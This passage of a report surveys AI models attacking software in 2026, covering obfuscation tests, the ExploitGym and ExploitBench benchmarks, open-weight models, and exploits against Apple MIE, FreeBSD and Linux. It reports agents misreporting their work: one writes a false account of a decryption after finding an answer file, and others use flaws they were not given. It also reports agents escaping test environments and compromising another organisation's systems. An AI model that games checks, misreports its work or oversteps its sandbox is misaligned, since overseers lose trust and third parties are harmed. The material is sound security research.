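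Larger programs remain a problem for AI models. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that between 2 and 39 per cent, depending on the type of program, were too large for a million-token context window once translated back into readable form. The strongest models had succeeded on small programs largely by fetching a lot of code at once and rarely going back to it, which does not work when the code doesn't fit.

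More money does not always help either. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. When a model failed, it had usually mapped the program's structure but not understood what the code was doing, and a larger budget or more reasoning effort turned few of these failures into successes. The paper attributes this to a limit of competence, not resources. Attackers can overcome friction by spending more if their model is already capable of each step. Otherwise they may have to wait for a better model, as the Firefox comparison suggests.

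Researchers disagree about how well obfuscation holds up, partly because they allow the models to do different things. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, from April 2026, expected agents to fail on obfuscated programs, because they rely on patterns seen in training and unfamiliar scrambling breaks those patterns. In the same month, engineers at a security company tested this on a small program that contained a password, as they report in Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*. They scrambled it in different ways and asked Opus 4.6 to recover the password by reading the code without running it:

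| Protection | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of scrambling | 4 of 6 |
| Two kinds combined | 3 of 6 |
| Heavier layering | 0 of 7 |

Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83, compared with 43 cents for the unprotected program. Another instance of the model supervised the test and stopped attempts that seemed stuck, and the engineers think more time and some guidance might have led to more successes. A few extra dollars are no obstacle to somebody who wants the secret in one particular program, but they matter more to somebody who analyses programs in bulk. At these prices, analysing 10,000 unprotected programs would cost $4,300, while analysing 10,000 heavily protected ones would cost about $48,000 and might reveal nothing.

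The engineers then used the same model to invent new kinds of scrambling. One hid the password check under 100,000 layers of encryption. A computer running the program removes them quickly, but a model that can only read the code has to simulate removing each layer in turn. Defenders can therefore also use models to add friction cheaply. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an average cost of $1.94 per program for this kind of protection, after a one-off $731 to work out the rules.

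In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering*, Quarkslab, a security company that works on software protection, tested whether agents using Claude models up to Opus 5 could recover text hidden in increasingly protected programs. The agents could run the code as well as read it. They ran the relevant pieces and collected the text when it appeared, typically in about 45 minutes, without ever undoing the obfuscation. Tests that only let agents read the code, like Elastic's, therefore probably overstate how much obfuscation protects against an attacker who can run the program.

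The agents also cheated. One found a file containing the answers, returned them and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still multiplies the effort an attack requires, and that AI mainly increases throughput, since agents can work in parallel overnight.

Quarkslab proposes making the hidden text depend on something that exists only on a genuine device, and returning a believable wrong answer anywhere else. The attacker could then no longer do all the work on a copy or quickly check the result. Memory tagging should instead fail with a visible crash, because the crash happens on the victim's machine and warns the defender. A crash on the attacker's own machine shows which check to remove. Quarkslab has not yet shown that its design works, and a determined attacker could buy a genuine device.

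### How much help the models needed

In the April tests, people still helped with the attacks, but less than before. Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw after a single request, whereas another company's researchers had needed to guide Opus 4.6 through exploiting the same flaw. The browser attacks needed more human help. The model found the flaws and built the first stage of the attack alone, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend the attack, in one case as far as the operating system's kernel. People also chose the targets, built the test environment, and spent several days checking and writing up the two kernel exploits.

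Help from an AI model is easier to reuse than an exploit writer's time. IAPS notes that weaker models have outperformed stronger ones when used in a system built for the task. An attacker can build such a system once and then run it against many programs.

Models have so far been less dependable in attacks on whole networks. IAPS describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten runs. The seven failed runs used up only tokens, but on a real network each could have alerted the defenders.

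### Later and open-weight models

By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer needed access to Anthropic's model, because Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside researchers also found GLM-5.3 highly capable.

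Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested this on Firefox with the sandbox in place. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised six recent releases for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it received no human help after the first instruction and chose the flaws itself. A Russian report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and that the model escaped the sandbox through a flaw nobody had published.

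| | Opus 4.6, March | Mythos Preview, April | GLM-5.3, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Flaws already found in Firefox | Flaws already found in its JavaScript engine | Published fixes not yet shipped |
| Firefox sandbox | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Result | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits | Exploits for all 6 releases tested |

The leading closed models have also improved. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same research set-up.

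Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's combined benchmark scores to estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A defence that holds only because getting past it takes the best closed model may therefore last about half a year.

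The gap is much wider on some tasks. Kimi K3 matched the best people at understanding small compiled programs, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, scored it at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model achieved code execution on none of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models did so on 20 on average.

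Epoch also tried its Firefox method on Chrome with GLM-5.3. It spent about $100,000, a hundred times the price of one Firefox exploit, and got no working attack. Chrome may have lacked a flaw that the attack needed, in which case spending more on that version would not have helped. The attack may instead have needed a better model.

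## How much do standard defences still stop?

Epoch's failed attack on Chrome left it unclear how much the browser's defences had mattered. Researchers can measure this by giving an agent a known flaw and comparing its results with the defences off and on. In May 2026, two groups released benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) that come close to this. ExploitGym reruns successful attacks with some defences switched on, and ExploitBench keeps every defence on and records how far each attack gets.

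### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from 898 real flaws that software makers had patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a compiled copy to experiment on, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. The agent had two hours to turn this input into an exploit that ran unauthorised code on a separate copy of the target.

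As in the Antiproof study, the agent had to return a newly generated secret, here one that only unauthorised code could read. Another AI agent then read the record of the run to check that the exploit had used the supplied flaw. GPT-5.5 returned the secret on 210 tasks but used a different flaw on 90 of them, and Mythos Preview returned it on 226 but used a different flaw on 69. The official counts exclude these attacks, so they understate how often the agents broke into their targets.

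Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the defences under test switched off. They also had the AI companies disable their misuse filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 never got past examining the target. With the filters disabled, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved between 4 and 15 each.

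The researchers then reran the solved tasks with defences on. Ordinary programs had stack canaries and address randomisation that also covered the program's own code. V8 had address randomisation and its internal sandbox. The kernel had address randomisation (KASLR) and a restriction on user namespaces. User namespaces let an ordinary program act as an administrator inside a private compartment, and so reach more of the kernel's code.

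| Exploits with defences off → on | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Other four models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The seven models had 369 successes between them, many on the same tasks, and the defences stopped 300 of those. They stopped a much smaller share of exploits by the strongest model, Mythos Preview. In V8, they stopped all 15 of GPT-5.4's exploits and 24 of GPT-5.5's 27, but only 21 of Mythos Preview's 38. In ordinary programs, 5 per cent of GPT-5.4's exploits still worked, compared with 14 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 23 per cent of Mythos Preview's. Much of the protection therefore depended on the attacker's skill, since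 defences that left only blind guessing would have cut every model's successes by about the same proportion.

There were too few kernel exploits to rank the models. Against the standard defences, 36 per cent of GPT-5.5's kernel exploits still worked, compared with 25 per cent of Mythos Preview's, but Mythos Preview would have been ahead if two more of its exploits had still worked.

If an attempt costs the same with or without the defences, these rates suggest that the defences make an exploit about 18 times as expensive for someone using GPT-5.4, 6 times for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 times for Mythos Preview. For example, Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, including failures, so all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each of the 120 exploits. If the same spending had produced only the 21 exploits that survived the defences, each would have cost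 nearly $1,500.

### What the reruns leave out

The survival rates mix the effect of the defences with luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and solves 50 of them. The researchers then switch on a defence that does nothing and rerun only those 50. The model solves about 25, so the defence seems to have stopped half the exploits. If they had rerun all 100 tasks, the model would have solved about 50 again, including about 25 that it failed the first time.

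Wang and colleagues attempted each task once and reran only the solved ones, so Mythos Preview's 45 exploits are best treated as a minimum. They did not report a second run with the defences still off, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. On ExploitBench, when Mythos Preview exploited a flaw at all, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three, so chance probably explains some of the drop.

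ExploitGym lets researchers switch each defence on or off separately, but the survival figures show only the defences' combined effect. They don't show whether canaries or address randomisation stopped more exploits, or whether V8's sandbox stopped more than its randomised addresses. Anyone deciding which mitigations are still worth their overhead would need those separate figures.

The test also covered few defences. It did not include control-flow integrity, shadow stacks or memory tagging, and it ran V8 without the process sandbox that Chrome puts around it. An attacker on a recent phone or a complete browser would face more layers of defence than these agents did.

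In other respects the agents had an easier task than real attackers. They could reset the target to a clean state and try again. Wang and colleagues report that some agents got past address randomisation partly by guessing, which is riskier on a victim's machine.

The two-hour limit understated what the agents could do. The two strongest models ran out of time on 24 and 36 per cent of tasks. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, but Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks at the end. The models also succeeded on different tasks. In two hours, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26. Counting the six-hour runs, the models together solved 239 tasks, so an attacker with several models could solve more than the best single model's score suggests.

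Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tasks itself, with an extra instruction file and one AI judge instead of two. When Wang and colleagues compared both judges with human reviewers on 58 runs, the judge Anthropic used wrongly accepted two exploits that had used a different flaw, and the other judge made no mistakes. This makes Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 a little less certain, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in survival.

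### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, using ordinary release builds with the engine's sandbox, address randomisation and canaries active throughout. As in ExploitGym, V8 ran outside the browser.

They divided exploitation into 16 stages, from running the flawed code to running code of the agent's choice, and wrote a program to check each one. To show that it could read memory outside the sandbox, for instance, an exploit had to return a random number that the checker had just hidden there. The checker ran each submission three times with different memory layouts and gave credit only if it worked every time, so an exploit that relied on a one-in-sixteen guess would pass about once in 4,096 submissions. None of the 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address earned credit.

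Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on every flaw and combined the stages it reached. Each run lasted up to 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by an action. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview and three of the eight models then available to the public.

| Number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model… | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
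| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox stopped nearly everything the public models tried. Five of the eight gained some control inside it, but only GPT-5.5 escaped, on two flaws. GPT-5.5 was also the only public model to achieve full code execution, which it did on one flaw when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's coding tool instead of their standard harness. A week later, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's leaderboard credited a model other than Mythos Preview with full code execution on two flaws.

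Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox with 21 of the 35 flaws that had given it control inside, and achieved full code execution with 18. Cheng and colleagues raise the second figure to 21 when they include runs in which the harness prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. In the main test, a run cost $204 on average, so the 123 runs cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw that led to full code execution.

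More turns would probably not have helped the public models much. Their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and Lee and Brumley conclude that the models lacked the necessary reasoning. They also point out that Mythos Preview had the same budget and tools. It got past V8's sandbox in hours, while the same sandbox was nearly impassable for the public models.

The benchmark ends once an agent's code runs inside V8. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a slightly different version, or whether an attacker could use them undetected.

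### Why the two benchmarks disagree about V8

With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9 per cent (17 of 185) of those in ExploitGym. Even with defences off, it solved 21 per cent of ExploitGym's V8 tasks.

The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. The flaws Lee and Brumley used come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, and each qualifies for a $10,000 reward that Google offers for a working exploit. ExploitGym mixes flaws that people reported with flaws that Google's automated fuzzers found, and agents did better on those people reported. A fuzzer records any crash, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Some ExploitGym tasks may therefore be impossible, and counting them as failures would make the defences look stronger than they are.

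The agents also received different help. ExploitGym agents had an input that triggered the flaw but no patch, while ExploitBench agents had the patch, which shows what the programmers got wrong and sometimes includes a test that triggers the flaw. ExploitBench agents could also submit work as often as they liked and learn each time which of the 16 stages they had reached, whereas ExploitGym agents learned only whether they had obtained the secret. An attacker working on an N-day also has the patch, but would have to build something like ExploitBench's checker.

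Time made a large difference for Mythos Preview. In the ExploitBench runs where it got outside the sandbox, it took just over two hours on average to do so, and still had to complete the exploit. ExploitGym's time limit would have stopped many of those runs. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because some companies' services respond slowly, which can make a model look incapable. They also gave each model three runs per flaw, while ExploitGym allowed one.

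These differences hardly affected GPT-5.5's results. It exploited 3 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym and at best 1 of the 41 in ExploitBench, about 2 per cent each. A model that rarely gets through the sandbox gains little from better flaws or more time. Both benchmarks' percentages depend on the flaws and rules used as well as on V8's defences, so comparisons over time are most meaningful when the flaws and rules stay the same.

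### Later models on ExploitGym

ExploitGym scores have risen considerably since May, partly because the test conditions changed. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4 per cent of tasks in the original two-hour test. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* later reported 25.95 per cent for the same model and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled, probably because the model had more time.

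OpenAI's September announcement of its new flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model solved 42.4 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks. Among earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 solved 30.4, 28.4 and 22 per cent. OpenAI ran its own two models without the six-hour limit and said this made little difference.

OpenAI used a revised benchmark of 869 tasks that keeps the agents offline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this discourages cheating and leaves agents fewer ways to break out of the test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions one such incident, in which agents running ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems.

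Scores like these don't show whether defences are stopping a smaller share of exploits. Wang and colleagues' main test runs with the defences off, and OpenAI's comparison gives one figure per model, not separate figures for defences off and on. The rise from 30 to 42 per cent shows that Astra turns more flaws into exploits than its predecessor, but canaries and KASLR could still be stopping the same share of those exploits.

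AI models' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them can improve at different rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model had become better at finding flaws but was still "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

AI models have also become better at exploiting kernel flaws. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks with the defences off, about 11 per cent. In November, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 55 per cent of the known Linux flaws it had reproduced. The two tests used different flaws, and the second counted only those the model had already triggered, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

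### Later models against V8 with its defences on

ExploitBench tests standard defences more directly because the sandbox stays on. Before it and ExploitGym existed, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks used to compare them, and Epoch AI noted that this could hide a large gap in exploit writing. Scores on ExploitBench then reached the maximum in less than four months. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview by the summer while using about a third of the output tokens. Astra scored 100 per cent in September.

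The scoring rule gives partial credit for intermediate stages but full marks only for code execution, so Astra must have achieved code execution on all 41 flaws. In May, Mythos Preview failed on 23 of them in the main test, or 20 with the prompted runs included. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, while Mythos Preview had three, or six with the prompted runs.

OpenAI suspects that Astra scored higher because it already knew some of the flaws, most of which had been public for some time. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw and used it instead, and the checker accepted the result. OpenAI therefore built a new test set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. The tests included official Chrome releases for Linux.

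| | ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | New set, 20 recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5%, including partial credit | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

Memorisation is not the only possible reason for Astra's fall from 100 to 39 per cent. The older test counts the best of five attempts at each flaw. The newer figure presumably averages repeated attempts, because 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92 per cent of them. Its chances surely varied from flaw to flaw, which would lower that figure, but the difference in scoring could still explain much of the gap. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution.

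Comparing the two models on the new flaws is more informative, because neither is likely to have seen those flaws in training. Astra succeeded at least three times as often as Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. V8's defences therefore stop a smaller share of attacks by the strongest models than they did in the spring.

For ordinary programs and the kernel, the evidence is weaker. ExploitGym's figures with defences off and on come from models released within a few weeks of each other, and the results follow model capability more closely than release date. GPT-5.5 came out after Mythos Preview but kept a smaller share of its exploits with defences on. Showing a trend would require repeating the comparison with newer models on the same flaws, preferably turning each defence on and off separately.

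### Tests on complete systems

OpenAI also asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Experts supervised the tests for safety but could not offer ideas. The model could run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours, it ran code outside the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the defences in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In this one case, adapting to the missing defences added about 40 per cent to the time. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account, within 12 hours.

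A separate OpenAI test covered software that can serve as a first layer of confinement, such as programs that run untrusted code or filter its network traffic. Astra defeated 10 of the 22 targets and Sol defeated one. OpenAI says its own systems have further layers behind this kind of software.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's tests ran without internet access, whereas OpenAI's browser and kernel tests allowed it, and the two companies may also have defined "hardened" differently.

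Some of Astra's successes in Irregular's tests had little to do with the defences that ExploitGym switches on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Canaries and address randomisation probably don't protect against a missing permission check.

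## Are strong defences broken, or gone around?

Attackers can break a strong defence or go around it. If they break it, for instance by finding a way to read its secret, it stops working against every flaw it was meant to cover. If they go around it, by using a flaw it does not cover or attacking a program in which nobody switched it on, it still works against the flaws it covers in programs that use it. A broken defence needs a new design, but a patch or a changed setting may be enough to stop an attack that goes around one.

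In the spring of 2026, researchers used Mythos Preview to attack the Linux kernel, the FreeBSD operating system and a Mac with Apple's newest memory defence. The model got much further against some than others.

### What Apple built

Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025, after about five years of work. On the iPhone 17, it always protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes. It combines memory tagging, stricter memory allocation, and measures that keep the tags secret.

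Apple's memory allocator keeps data for different purposes in separate areas. A kiosk built this way would store visitors' names in one area and staff records in another, so an old pointer to a deleted name could only reach another name. Apple brought this allocator to the kernel with iOS 15 and to ordinary programs with iOS 17, so older iPhones have it too. But the areas consist of whole 16-kilobyte pages, and the allocator cannot protect small neighbouring items of the same kind from each other.

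Apple uses memory tags for small neighbouring blocks and leaves larger blocks to the allocator, which reduces the number of checks and the slowdown they cause. The checks are synchronous, so a mismatch stops the program at once. Arm's design also allows the processor to report a mismatch slightly later, but Apple rejected that mode because an attacker could act before the report. Apple also found that the 2019 version of Arm's design did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an overflow that started in tagged memory could change untagged memory freely. The 2022 version fixed this.

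The remaining measures keep the tags secret. A separate monitor, designed to stay secure even after an attacker controls the kernel, protects tag storage. The system often reseeds the random generator that picks new tags, so that attackers cannot predict them. Apple also designed the processor so that a tag's value has no effect on the instructions it runs ahead of time. Google's Pixel phones lack this last protection, and researchers showed that attackers could learn tags on a Pixel from small timing differences and so bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. This breaks the defence, because an attacker who can read the tags can get past the checks whichever flaw they start from. Apple once made a similar mistake with the signatures it uses to detect changes to important pointers. In the first version, timing differences could reveal which signatures were valid.

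Apple did not fully close one other route, a processor weakness called Spectre variant 1, because the general fixes slow programs too much. Instead, MIE makes the route harder to use by limiting what each leak reveals. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more leaks for a 95 per cent chance of a working exploit. If the leaks are independent, each one gives the attacker about an 11 per cent chance.

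### Apple's own tests

Apple's offensive research team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and then on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains previously used against iPhones so that they would work despite MIE. Apple's published chart covers six chains, and MIE stops all of them. The team also tried the recent flaws it thought were most likely to survive MIE. Attackers can usually replace a repaired memory flaw with another, but Apple says MIE blocked so many steps that new flaws did not get any of the chains working again.

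Some flaws do survive. Apple gives the example of an overflow that stays inside a single block of memory, where everything has the same tag. It calls such flaws "extremely rare" and says that even fewer would support a complete attack.

How reassuring that is depends on how many flaws the attacker has to choose from. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one flaw in 200 can get past MIE. A team that tries 20 flaws has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none that work, and would then reasonably conclude that the defence holds. An attacker whose AI model finds 400 flaws should expect two that work. Apple deliberately chose difficult flaws, which makes its test stronger than one on a random sample. But a defence that leaves only rare flaws usable still relies partly on the effort of finding them, and AI models have greatly reduced that effort.

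### Calif's attack on a Mac

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit for the macOS kernel on a machine with MIE. It ran on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and took an attacker from an ordinary user's account to full control of the computer. A Calif researcher found the two flaws it used on 25 April, a second joined two days later and a third built the tools. The exploit worked on 1 May. The company had been studying how AI could help attackers deal with memory tagging, and says it came across this route by accident.

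Calif describes the exploit as data-only. Like the kiosk visitor who changes only the staff flag, the attacker does not need to forge the signed pointers that determine which code runs next.

Changing only data is not enough to avoid the tag checks, however. If the name and the staff record are in separate blocks with different tags, a name that spills from one into the other still stops the program. The attacker needs a flaw that misuses memory through a pointer with the correct tag. For example, the kiosk might keep a visitor's name and staff flag in one block, so an overlong name reaches the flag without crossing into memory with a different tag. Or the kiosk might mistake a visitor's record for another kind of record and read the visitor's age as a staff number. Both errors pass the tag check because it checks only whether the pointer's tag matches the block's, not whether the program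 is using the block correctly.

Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, posted in July, describes two flaws of this kind: one disclosed uncleared kernel memory, and the other made the kernel treat one kind of data as another. Tagging is designed to catch a program running past the end of a block or using a block after giving it up, and neither flaw starts with those errors. So Calif appears to have found a gap in what MIE covers. It did not announce a general way of reading or predicting tags, and it wrote that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof". Apple had said much the same when it introduced the defence.

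### How much the people contributed

Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout the exploit's development. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they were of known kinds. The model was less able to deal with MIE by itself, and Calif credits its own experts with that part. Heelan's agents also relied on weaknesses that people had already described. MIE was only a few months old, so models had much less published experience to draw on.

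How much time the model saved is unclear, because Calif did not have a second team try the same thing without it. Employing three specialists for less than a week costs far less than the millions of dollars that Apple attributes to a spyware chain, but spyware has to get into a stranger's phone from outside, usually escape from a sandbox, and then work reliably on many devices, whereas Calif began with an account on the machine.

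Apple released macOS 26.6 on 27 July (*About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6*, 2026), and Calif confirmed the same day that the update contained the fixes. They removed those two flaws but would not by themselves stop someone who found another pair with the same effect. Calif had meanwhile kept reporting problems, 38 since March.

### Attempts to repeat it

After the flaws were repaired, Calif published an account of them and invited anyone, human or machine, to build an exploit for a Mac with MIE fully enabled. Calif had not yet revealed its own method.

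The security researcher Matt Suiche gave the job to an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K3. Suiche (2026) reports in *Calif MIE, Part I* that the agent worked for 43 hours over five days and used nearly nine million tokens. He left the technical choices to the agent but sometimes told it that it had reached a dead end. The agent found a way to read and change parts of kernel memory, which is a long way into an attack, but never gained full control.

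Some of the defences that stopped the agent were hard to get past by retrying. The kernel kept users' privileges in memory that ordinary kernel code cannot change, and it signed the pointers that would have been most useful to replace. Address randomisation caused the longest delay. The agent needed the address of a specific record, but that address changed whenever the machine restarted, and the available leak rarely revealed it.

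This is weak evidence about MIE in either direction. Most of the work took place in a virtual machine, where the leak disclosed less than it would on a busy real Mac. Suiche's list of the active defences includes address randomisation and signed pointers but not memory tagging. The agent also wrote the account itself, so its opinion that it failed only because of bad luck deserves some caution. The attempt does show that a good open-weight model, given the two flaws and a description of how they worked, could not finish in the time Calif's experts had needed.

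Calif then turned to phones. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo'da iOS 27.1 jailbreak'ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) describes a jailbreak that the company demonstrated in October on an iPhone Duo, on the day the phone went on sale. A jailbreak removes Apple's limits on what a phone can run, and usually requires control of its operating system. Calif did not release a tool, and Apple moved to close the flaws with iOS 27.2. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* also covers an iPhone jailbreak that got past MIE, and Apple's update to counter it. A new jailbreak followed in early November. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that it survived both the iOS 27.2 update and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people whom spyware makers might target.

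The person who jailbreaks a phone normally has it in their hands and wants the attack to succeed, so these demonstrations are easier than breaking into somebody else's phone. But the demonstrations do rule out one possible explanation of the May result, that MIE was weak only on the Mac.

### FreeBSD: a canary that was not there

FreeBSD is a free operating system that many servers use. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in its network file-sharing service. An attacker who could reach that service could take complete control of the machine without logging in.

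As with the kiosk's sixty-letter name, an overlong input could reach the return address. FreeBSD built its kernel with stack canaries, but the compiler option it used adds a canary only to functions that contain an array of characters, because such arrays usually hold text and text often overflows. The programmer had declared this buffer as an array of whole numbers, so the compiler added no check, even though the buffer overflowed in the same way.

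FreeBSD also does not randomise its kernel's address, so the model did not have to find the kernel's code. Carlini and colleagues report that the exploit chained together 20 fragments of that code. The only real obstacle was a value that every request had to contain, which callers could work out with information from the server.

The model did not defeat canaries or kernel address randomisation in this case, because neither was present where it mattered. If the function had contained a canary, the attacker would have needed another flaw to disclose it. Guessing it would have been hopeless, because a canary on a 64-bit machine has far more possible values than a memory tag, and a wrong guess crashes the machine.

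This gap had an easy fix. Since 2014, compilers have offered a broader option that adds canaries to functions with any kind of array, though it slows the program somewhat. A person reviewing the vulnerable function could easily have assumed it had a canary, since the kernel as a whole used them. An attacker has to look at the compiled program, which shows whether the canary is there, and a model can check thousands of functions this way.

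### Linux: remote attempts that failed

Linux has both of the defences that FreeBSD's vulnerable function lacked, along with many others. Several thousand scans by the same model led to no exploit that worked from another computer. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence.

Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by switching the defences off. ExploitGym's results allow a rough check. Mythos Preview exploited 12 of the benchmark's 193 kernel flaws (about 6 per cent) with the defences off, and 3 with them on. Suppose the scans had produced 20 flaws that were reachable from outside, each as likely to yield an exploit as those in the benchmark. The model would have failed on all 20 more than a quarter of the time with the defences off, and about three-quarters of the time with them on. The benchmark used different flaws and a two-hour limit, so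 these percentages do not carry over exactly. But finding no exploits would be fairly common in either case, so that result cannot show how much the defences contributed.

The same model attacked Linux and FreeBSD in the same period, and succeeded from outside only against FreeBSD, which had no canary in the vulnerable function and did not randomise kernel addresses. Part of the difference may lie in the flaws. A simple stack overflow that reaches the return address is among the easiest to exploit, and the Linux flaws may have been harder.

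The model did much better when it attacked from a program already running on the machine, with exploits that each chained two to four flaws. Some relied on race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A local program can start both operations itself and repeat them until the timing works, while a remote attacker has much less control.

The exploits that defeated address randomisation did so by learning an address. This kind of leak is less damaging than the timing leak in the Pixel's tags because a software update can close it. The local results also show that working defences can still be insufficient. One flaw was enough on FreeBSD, but the model had to find and combine several on Linux, and it succeeded.

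All of this describes a model from April. Later models write kernel exploits more often, although the published figures for them mostly concern flaws that already have a patch. The failure to break into Linux from outside may no longer hold for GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

### What kind of gap each attacker used

The attacks in these cases got past defences for quite different reasons, and the makers have different ways to respond.

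| Defence and system | What let the attacker past | What the maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary, FreeBSD | The compiler had not added one to that function | Choose a wider compiler option |
| Kernel address randomisation, FreeBSD | The system did not have it | Add it |
| Kernel address randomisation, Linux, local attacks | Another flaw, or the kernel itself, disclosed an address | Find and close each leak |
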